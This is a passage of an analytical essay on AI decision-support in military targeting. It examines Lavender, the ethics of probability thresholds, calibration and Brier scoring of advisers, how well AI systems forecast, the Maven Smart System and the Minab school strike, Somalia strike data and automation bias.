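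Andersin puts more weight on time and understanding, arguing that officers must have long enough to examine a recommendation, know what information it came from, and make a separate legal assessment. She admits that nobody has established how much time the law requires. Facial recognition may help officers confirm who someone is, and an army that has it may even be obliged to use it, but it can't determine whether that person is a lawful target. She also suggests limiting these systems to certain tasks and restricting them in places with many civilians.

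In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that when software identifies, selects and nominates targets, it can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally important decisions. They therefore question the assumption that such systems are harmless because a person formally decides. They want regulators, who have concentrated on autonomous weapons, to pay attention to these systems too.

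The reported check that a target was male shows how little human review may contribute. In the imaginary territory, if half of the 9,700 wrongly flagged civilians are women, the check removes 4,850 people and cuts the civilian share of the list from 26 to 15 per cent. But if the formula already gives women low scores, nearly all the wrongly flagged civilians are men, and the check removes almost no one. In either case, it does not protect male civilians. Based on this testimony, it is difficult to see how the army did everything feasible.

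One source defended the short reviews by saying that in war there is no time to investigate every target. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 50 analysts working 12 hours a day could complete in a little over ten days. Ten minutes may not be enough, and trained analysts were surely scarce. Still, the army could have attacked fewer junior members at a time, and the officers said no military activity was taking place in many of the homes it bombed. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) maintains that an armed force cannot deliberately shorten the time for verification and then use the lack of time as an excuse.

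### How certain is certain enough

The law sets no numerical threshold, so it remains a moral question how probable it must be that someone is a combatant before it is permissible to kill them.

The philosopher Seth Lazar argued in *Sparing Civilians* (2015) that killing an innocent person is worse when the killer's evidence made that person's innocence more likely. On this view, an officer who kills a civilian after ignoring a 64 per cent chance of error does something worse than one who faced a 1 per cent chance. In a later paper, *In Dubious Battle* (2018), Lazar favoured weighing the possible wrongs by their probabilities rather than requiring the same level of certainty in every case.

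Suppose, to simplify, that killing an innocent person is ten times as bad as failing to save someone from an attack, and that killing a combatant is not wrong at all. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the target is innocent, the killing must be expected to save at least one life to be justified. At 26 per cent it must be expected to save 2.6 lives, and at 64 per cent, 6.4. Killing a man who is aiming a rocket launcher at a crowd might meet any of these conditions, but killing a junior member asleep at home might not meet even the lowest. One of the Israeli officers called such men "garbage targets" because, he said, they mattered so little to the fighting.

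Adil Haque, a scholar of the law of war, sets a stricter condition in *Law and Morality at War* (2017). Soldiers should presume that a person is a civilian, and may deliberately kill that person only if their evidence gives them decisive reason to believe otherwise. High military value cannot make up for weak evidence about identity. On this view, being on a list that is 64 per cent civilian is not enough to justify attacking someone, and being on a list that is 26 per cent civilian is almost certainly not enough either.

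Haque's condition gives the individual more protection from a commander who exaggerates what a killing will achieve, but Lazar's approach better explains why soldiers facing a probable suicide bomber may act on less evidence than an analyst who can wait. The two lead to the same result for most people on a list like Lavender's, because killing them had little military value and there was time to gather more evidence.

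A harder question is whether a score alone can ever be a decisive reason to target someone. Suppose 99 of the 100 men in a building are combatants. Each man is then 99 per cent likely to be one, but nobody knows anything that distinguishes the civilian from the rest. People who think only the probability matters will treat this the same as an identification by an eyewitness who is right 99 per cent of the time. Those who think each person is owed a reason specific to him will want evidence that would probably have been different if he were a civilian. A score based on a man's own messages comes closer to meeting that standard than his presence in the building does, but a score based on his neighbourhood and age is hardly any closer.

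### One mistake and thousands

An officer who is 90 per cent sure about one man can honestly believe that he is attacking a combatant, but a commander who approves 1,000 attacks with the same confidence should expect about 100 of them to be aimed at civilians. One of the Israeli officers described this attitude: "Mistakes were treated statistically."

If the single attack was right, the thousand may be right too, because the military benefits add up as well as the deaths, and on Lazar's approach the balance might stay the same. In practice, though, an army that expands its list from a few dozen commanders to every junior member gains less from each attack. Checks also become more worthwhile as the list grows. If 10 per cent of the names are errors and one feature causes half of them, correcting that feature would spare one civilian on a list of 20 names and 1,850 on a list of 37,000. The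 developers do that work once in either case, so it is much harder to call the correction infeasible for the longer list.

A formula also repeats its mistakes. If it treats frequent calls to known militants as suspicious, it may flag their relatives, the police and rescue workers throughout the territory, whereas a hundred analysts would probably not all make the same error. But a repeated error is easier to find and correct if somebody is looking for it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while using it, though the army says it regularly updates the database and verifies the data.

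The best defence of these systems is that human analysts also make mistakes. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". The army told The Washington Post, in a report the NZ Herald carried, that its tools had made a human-led process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. After the strike on the school in Minab, an internal report blamed human error rather than the technology. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* responds that the two are hard to separate because such systems shape the information people work with. Wolf, who wants much stronger precautions, agrees that software does not necessarily make more errors than people.

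Comparing Lavender's accuracy with that of human analysts requires an error rate for analysts who assess the same population under the same pressure, and neither the army nor its critics have published one. The reported check of Lavender cannot provide that rate, because the staff treated their own judgement as correct and counted every disagreement as the system's error.

Even a system that makes fewer errors than people can lead to more deaths. Before the war, according to the officers, analysts investigated a few dozen senior targets by hand. If they were wrong about 10 per cent of 50 people, they marked five by mistake. A system that was wrong half as often but marked 37,000 people would mark 1,850 by mistake. That would be an improvement if the army would otherwise have attacked the same number of people on worse evidence. If it would otherwise have left most of them alone because it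 had no way of finding them, the lower error rate does not justify using the system.

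## Calibration and the records needed to test it

Lavender's reported accuracy of 90 per cent concerns yes-or-no judgements, each of which is right or wrong. An adviser that gives a strike a 5 per cent chance of killing a civilian is harder to check, because no single result contradicts the forecast. If a civilian dies, the forecast may have been too low, or the death may have been bad luck. Luck largely evens out over hundreds of strikes, so testing such an adviser means comparing many of its forecasts with what happened. Armed forces rarely keep the records this requires, and gaps in them can make a poor adviser look accurate.

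### Scoring an adviser

An adviser's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen, and they show discrimination if they are higher for strikes that turn out to kill civilians than for those that don't. In a city where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts show no discrimination because they are the same on wet and dry days, so they can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

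The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and results, reflects both qualities:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − y)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Σ means the sum of the squared gaps between p and y over all the forecasts. Zero is a perfect score, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

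Suppose an adviser gives each of 200 strikes a 5 per cent chance of killing a civilian, and 30 of them (15 per cent) do. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is (0.05 − 1)², or 0.9025, for each of those 30 strikes and 0.05², or 0.0025, for each of the other 170. These add up to 27.5, and dividing by 200 gives a Brier score of 0.1375. Forecasting 15 per cent for every strike would have scored better, at 0.1275.

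The difference is only 0.01, although a forecast of 5 per cent understates the danger by a factor of three. Someone who looked only at the scores could easily think the error unimportant. It is easier to see when the score is split into parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

The variance depends only on how common the event is, and here it is 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. Discrimination is zero for anyone who gives every strike the same chance. The calibration error of the 5 per cent forecasts is (0.05 − 0.15)², or 0.01, which accounts for the whole difference.

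Now suppose another adviser separates the riskier half of the strikes from the rest. It gives those 100 strikes a 24 per cent chance of killing civilians and the other 100 a 6 per cent chance, and 24 of the first group and 6 of the second do kill civilians. Its calibration is perfect, and its discrimination of 0.0081 lowers its score to 0.1194. Although the improvement is small, a commander could use these forecasts to call off the riskier hundred and avoid 24 of the 30 harmful strikes.

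### Civilian deaths that nobody records

Suppose investigators learn of only 10 of the 30 harmful strikes and count the other 20 as harmless. The record then shows civilian deaths in 5 per cent of strikes, and the adviser who forecast 5 per cent looks perfectly calibrated. The table assumes that investigators miss the same share of harmful strikes in both halves.

| Forecasts | Brier score on the true results | Brier score on the incomplete record |
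|---|---|---|
| 5% for every strike | 0.1375 | 0.0475 |
| 15% for every strike | 0.1275 | 0.0575 |
| 24% for the riskier half, 6% for the rest | 0.1194 | 0.0602 |

The incomplete record reverses the advisers' ranking, so the best adviser gets the worst score. An air force that used this record to choose an adviser, or to train an AI system, would get forecasts that understate the danger. More data of the same kind would not help, because 20,000 strikes with the same share missing would also point to 5 per cent.

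A gap of this size is quite possible, given the problems Lewis described in counting the dead from the air. The deaths that investigators miss are also unlikely to be random. Investigators have the least reason to search the ruins of a building that everyone believed was empty, but deaths found there would show that a low forecast had been wrong.

### Strikes that never happen, rare events and new conditions

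A commander who calls off every strike with a forecast chance of casualties above 10 per cent will never learn whether the high forecasts were right. If the adviser estimates 40 per cent when the true chance is 5 per cent, the strike is called off and the record never shows the mistake. Better record-keeping can't solve this, just as it couldn't show how many casualties an invasion of Japan would have caused.

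Claims that an event is rare are hard to check because a short run of cases without one is weak evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its system mistakes a civilian building for a military one in under 1 per cent of cases, and cites 100 test cases without a mistake. A system with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent would have about a 37 per cent chance of the same result (0.99^100). Over 300 cases that chance falls to 4.9 per cent, so the developer needs about 300 cases without a mistake to support "under 1 per cent" with 95 per cent confidence. If the system makes one mistake, the developer needs 473 cases in total. Supporting "under 0.1 per cent" with the same confidence takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

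These numbers hold only if the cases are independent and every mistake comes to light. Three hundred photographs of the same ten buildings would provide much less evidence than photographs of 300 different buildings. If investigators discover only a third of the mistakes, 300 apparently clean cases support only the claim that the error rate is under 3 per cent, and the developer needs about 900 to support a claim of under 1 per cent.

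An adviser can also pass a fair test and then fail because conditions have changed. Suppose an air force tests an adviser on 900 strikes in open country, 27 of which kill civilians, and 100 strikes in towns, 23 of which do. The adviser gives every strike a 5 per cent chance of killing civilians, and since 50 of the 1,000 do, its calibration looks perfect. If the war then moves into a city, the true rate may be 23 per cent while the adviser still forecasts 5 per cent. Testing open country and towns separately would have revealed this problem. But nobody can test in advance for every change that war brings, such as families crowding into a house to escape a battle, or an enemy who learns what the system looks for and hides it.

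### Canadian analysts and national security officials

Most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*). Canada is an exception. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines reports that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. The internal versions contained numerical probabilities, such as a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war in the next six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division determined whether the forecast events had happened.

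The analysts did very well. Of their 1,514 forecasts, 94 per cent were on the right side of 50 per cent, and the average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Giving the overall frequency of the events as every forecast would have scored 0.240. The analysts were underconfident, since events they considered likely happened more often than they had forecast and events they considered unlikely happened less often. The typical gap between their probabilities and the actual frequencies was about 13 percentage points. Making every forecast more extreme by a fixed formula reduced that gap to about 4 points, but Mandel and Barnes chose the formula using the same forecasts and warn against applying it elsewhere without a new check.

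They left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the analysts had worded them too loosely to tell clearly whether the event had occurred. Coding those outcomes as partly or wholly uncertain raised the Brier score only to 0.090. They also left out conditional forecasts ("if X happens, Y is likely"), which made up 15 per cent of all the judgements in the reports. This omission matters more for military advice, because a commander choosing between two plans needs conditional forecasts.

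Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, worried that the analysts might have done much better than experts in earlier research because their questions were easier. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 2,013 forecasts and again found good calibration and some underconfidence. It found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for the good calibration.

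Friedman's survey of officials is much less encouraging. The 1,894 participants, from more than forty NATO allies and partners, made 63,130 judgements. Most concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When the officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. The two minutes of training improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274, which is still worse than 0.25.

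The officials also tended to overestimate the probability of whichever statement they were given. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and asked others the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110 per cent instead of 100. If the same tendency affects targeting, an officer who asks how likely a man is to be a combatant will get too high a figure, and could detect this by also asking how likely he is to be a civilian.

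The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, their managers reviewed the forecasts, and the analysts had to defend them to sceptical readers. The officials in the survey answered 30 to 40 questions in a single sitting with nothing at stake. Friedman therefore treats the survey results as a measure of intuition, but points out that officers under time pressure often have little else to rely on. Probably the Canadian record is a better guide to a staff estimate that took a week, and the survey is a better guide to a judgement made in the minutes before a strike.

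### The Gulf War forecasts

There are too few forecasts of a whole war's casualties to score them this way. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution estimated roughly 3,000 to 16,000 American casualties, including about 1,000 to 4,000 dead. The political scientist John Mearsheimer expected a quick victory with losses of fewer than 1,000. The official count was 148 killed in action and 467 wounded, so even the low end of Epstein's range was about five times the actual total of 615.

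Much of the Iraqi army surrendered or retreated in 1991 after more than five weeks of bombing, so any forecast that assumed hard fighting on the ground was bound to be too high. According to Giangreco, casualties in the Pacific war had usually exceeded the estimates. A planner who had learned from that war to raise every forecast would have overestimated the 1991 casualties by even more. A single miss can't show whether a forecaster is badly calibrated, because a range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the result should still miss one time in ten.

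### AI systems against skilled forecasters

Language models have a large and fast-growing forecasting record because researchers can give them hundreds of questions at once. The best-known test, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters still had a clear lead on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on those questions, and that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind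 were statistically indistinguishable from them overall.

The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. It last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so people and AI systems have answered different questions, and it has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, complains in *Not So Fast* that the institute is measuring improving systems against a fixed human baseline.

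The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. To calculate the score, it divides the probability the bots gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

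| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means a difference of about 0.3 per cent, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. The spring result comes from 99 shared questions (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

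These results show that the best AI forecasting systems now match the best people on ordinary questions about world events. Many of these systems combine several models and research extensively before answering. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems. An officer who types a question into a chatbot may therefore get a worse forecast than the top leaderboard scores suggest.

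Some of the success may also come from copying market prices, which don't exist for questions such as how many civilians are in a house. Good Judgment quotes the ForecastBench team's finding that several models simply copied the market prices in their prompts. Forecasts from one of them, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line*, an analysis from August 2026, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably did better.

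### How well language models state their confidence

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave eight recent models 287 yes-or-no questions about events after 1 July 2026, by which time the models' pretraining data had ended. The models could search only material from before that date and could not see market prices. On the 54 questions that also had a market, the leading models did about as well as the market price. Without search, every model did worse than the market.

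GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.173, followed closely by Claude Opus 5.5 at about 0.181. These scores don't show that either model forecasts worse than the Canadian analysts, who faced different questions. The two models differed much more in calibration. Wang and colleagues sorted each model's forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and compared the average forecast in each group with the share of events that happened. The average gap, weighted by group size, was 5.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5.

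With only 287 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose answers were spread evenly over the ten groups would show an average gap of about 6 points by chance. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore consistent with good calibration, while Claude Opus 5.5's is harder to explain by chance. A buyer who compared only the models' accuracy would have missed this difference. It matters most when a decision depends on the size of a probability, as when a commander decides whether a 5 per cent risk to civilians is acceptable.

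Searching helped every model overall, but it helped little on questions about geopolitics, where some models did worse when they searched. Wang and colleagues suggest that much of what the models found was commentary and competing predictions. In some of the failures they traced, a model had applied sound evidence to the wrong case because the topic was similar. In others, the public consensus was wrong and the search results only repeated it.

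### How closely the tests resemble war

Test questions need answers that become public within weeks or months. Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and what petrol would cost in April. ForecastBench includes questions based on a database of armed conflict. A model that does well on these may also be good at the broad questions in the Canadian reports, such as whether a country will start a war within six months, because such forecasts draw largely on public news and the answer eventually becomes clear.

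A question about one strike is much less like the test questions. The evidence may be a few minutes of video and an intercepted call, the enemy may be trying to deceive observers, and perhaps nobody will ever count the dead. We can infer very little about how a model would perform there from a good record on elections and oil prices. Wang and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that a system is suitable for high-stakes use.

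AI systems are also weak at conditional forecasts, which a commander needs to compare two plans. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such forecasts about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he consulted in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but still rated AI below the best superforecasters on these questions. The institute is now studying the problem with a computer strategy game, Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see the results of both choices. A system that fails this test would be a poor guide to choices in war, but a pass would be evidence of skill only in the game.

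Good general forecasters can also fail badly in a field that is changing fast. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. A single miss like this could be chance, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. War can change just as quickly when one side introduces a new weapon or tactic.

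Even if the questions were similar, a few hundred of them could not establish that a system's very low probabilities are right. On a measure that averages errors in percentage points, forecasting 1 per cent when the true probability is 5 per cent is a 4-point error, which counts as less than half as serious as forecasting 60 per cent when the true probability is 70 per cent. But if a commander approves 1,000 strikes, each with a stated 1 per cent chance of killing civilians and a true chance of 5 per cent, about 50 of them will kill civilians instead of the expected 10.

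## Language models and targeting platforms as advisers

In the late 1970s the KGB built a computer model that compared Soviet military, economic and political strength with that of the United States. It became part of RYAN, a programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990), which reviewed secret intelligence for the White House, reported in *The Soviet "War Scare"* that the model combined about 40,000 weighted items and scored the Soviet Union against a fixed value of 100 for the United States. The designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 its score had fallen to 45.

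The KGB model's score of 45 expressed Soviet national strength as a percentage of American strength. Somebody had to choose the weights behind the score, as well as the thresholds of 60 and 40, and no event could have shown that the score was wrong. If the model had instead given a 45 per cent chance of war within a year, the KGB could at least have compared a series of such forecasts with what happened.

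The KGB also sent telegrams telling its officers in Western capitals what to look for. Oleg Gordievsky, who served in its London office while secretly working for Britain, published some of them with the historian Christopher Andrew in *Instructions from the Centre* (1991). Headquarters asked officers to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings regularly, and to report blood drives. It also asked for the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid.

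A lit window is evidence of an attack only if windows are lit more often before attacks than at other times, and nobody had records showing whether they were. According to Gordievsky, the officers in London did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. The reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. Historians still dispute how close this came to causing a war during a NATO exercise in November 1983.

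### What the Maven Smart System does

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, gives advice on individual buildings and vehicles. Project Maven began in 2017 as a way to search drone footage with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the platform now collects radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield. Officers can ask for a list of targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. The software also proposes which unit should attack, from what direction and with which weapon. After an attack, it can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

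Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the platform in late 2024, and accounts of its role differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude quickly scans and summarises documents. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* (Channel 4 News) cites a source close to Anthropic who said Claude did not draw up target lists. The Decoder, however, reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

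Some of this disagreement may be about what "creating" a target means. A language model can affect what gets bombed without creating a target, for example by writing a summary that draws an officer's attention to a building, or by moving the building from 900th place to 40th in a ranking. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic's products in a dispute over their permitted uses, and has recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to take over.

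In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven's computer vision identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may well have improved by 2026. Like the 90 per cent figure for Israel's Lavender system, the 60 per cent figure does not separate very different kinds of error, such as failing to notice a tank and mistaking a tractor for one.

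### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. By 11 March, the US had hit 5,500 targets, and an Israeli official said Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. Five people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that both militaries were using Maven, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The White House said the US hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. According to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

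*Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, reports that American officials credit AI systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day. That is about three times as many as US forces hit. The public totals fit two explanations. Officers may have checked the suggestions and rejected two out of three, in which case human review had a large effect. Or there may have been too few aircraft and missiles to attack everything on the list, and the targets that were attacked may have received very little review.

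Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days. The White House claimed that every American target was a legitimate military one. The US had 13,000 targets, but we can't calculate how many civilians died per American target because Israel was bombing too. The military's collateral damage estimates for these strikes are also secret, so we don't know whether the deaths were more or fewer than the two militaries expected.

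### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. KEYT cites a higher count from Iranian state media of 168 children and 14 adults killed.

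The site's history is fairly well established. The building stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). Commercial satellite images from 2018 show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which still listed the site as a military facility in 2026.

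Accounts of AI's role in the error have changed over time. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled target lists over many years. They thought AI would probably have caught the mistake, since comparing old and new images, or even searching the internet, could have revealed the school.

Reports in the autumn described a larger role for AI. EconoTimes summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The investigation found that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at Central Command had placed too much confidence in those recommendations. Some had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on the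 American coverage. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

The March and autumn accounts can be reconciled despite the argument over blame. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and Maven then passed it on as a recommendation, so neither "human error" nor "AI error" describes the failure well. An officer who believes that software has already checked for old data has less reason to check himself, and if the software never did, nobody did.

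Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) points to two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike on misidentified people killed 10 civilians. These strikes are good evidence that armed forces make such mistakes without much help from AI, but they don't show that Maven made no difference in Minab. A platform that cuts hours of work on a target list to minutes also cuts the time in which someone might notice signs of civilian use, such as a football pitch. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which it would be whether a person or a machine produced the list.

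It is still unknown whether a language model processed any document about the site, how long anyone spent reviewing it, or whether anyone requested an automated comparison of satellite images. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October.

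### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) tried to find out using records from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. He compared alleged American strikes in the two years before its introduction with those in the two years after. The first, second and fourth rows of the table come from a summary of the investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the third is derived from those rows.

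| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. With only 64 strikes in the first period, the change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could easily be due to chance.

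The number of strikes rose sharply, and one of Maven's purposes is to find more targets faster. But in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which lifted Obama's near-certainty rule there. Donald Bolduc, then commander of US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without Maven.

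Some of the difference may come from how the deaths were recorded, because another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 likely civilian deaths since 2007. The two periods in the table add up to 104, which is above the low end of that range, so the two totals probably use different standards of evidence.

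To isolate the software's effect, researchers would have to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not always know. In February 2024, an American strike in Iraq killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A spokesman first said there was no indication that AI was involved, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 for which an official had credited Maven, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

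The data support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia. Many readers will take the investigation's subtitle about increased civilian harm to mean that Maven caused the extra deaths, a stronger claim that the data don't support.

He also describes a case in which better detection may have led to deaths. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his account. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection gave no information about who was in it.

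### Claims of precision and speed

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the Iran campaign that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Palantir calls its technology critical to protecting civilians in war. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then directed the agency in charge of Maven, said a 20-person targeting team using it had outperformed the 2,000-person cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If the 20 people split the review of those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

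The Pentagon's one figure that directly concerns civilians comes from an army exercise, in which it reports that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent. At that rate, a check that used to take an hour would take less than two minutes. A commander could use the time saved to examine each target far more thoroughly, or to approve about thirty times as many. Only more thorough examination would make any one strike safer, and the 97 per cent figure does not show how the time would be used.

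AI could plausibly help protect civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. Users choose which data it searches, and an AI component can add signs of civilians from recent photographs, social media or aid workers' reports. The company's engineers acknowledge that the military's standard list of protected sites can be out of date. A tool like this could have found the school in Minab if somebody had given it the right data. If it had only searched the same outdated records again, it would have made the officers more confident without finding the school.

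Evidence that targeting software protects civilians better would need to measure harm to people rather than time saved. The most direct evidence would come from investigators on the ground counting civilian deaths in comparable strikes planned with and without the software. They should report totals as well as rates, since a lower death rate per strike can still mean more deaths if there are more strikes.

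An army could gather some of this evidence in peacetime. It could take a practice list of 500 targets, hide among them 50 former barracks that are now schools or clinics, and count how many of those 50 each team removes with and without Maven. Shoker and Dorsey similarly argue that tests should cover the whole arrangement, including the data, the officers and the time pressure, and that AI companies' tests in controlled conditions reveal little about it.

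### When people accept the machine's answer

Researchers have long studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, in experiments. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Those with a computer aid noticed 59 per cent of the events that the aid failed to report, while those without one noticed 97 per cent of the same events. Something similar seems to have happened in Minab, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old data.

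In the closest experiment to a decision to kill, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed people brief images of possible targets and asked whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports that when the robot disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases and became much less accurate as a result. The participants were not soldiers and nobody was in danger, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a headquarters. It could be larger there, because the participants had nothing to gain by deferring and no superior pressing them for more targets.

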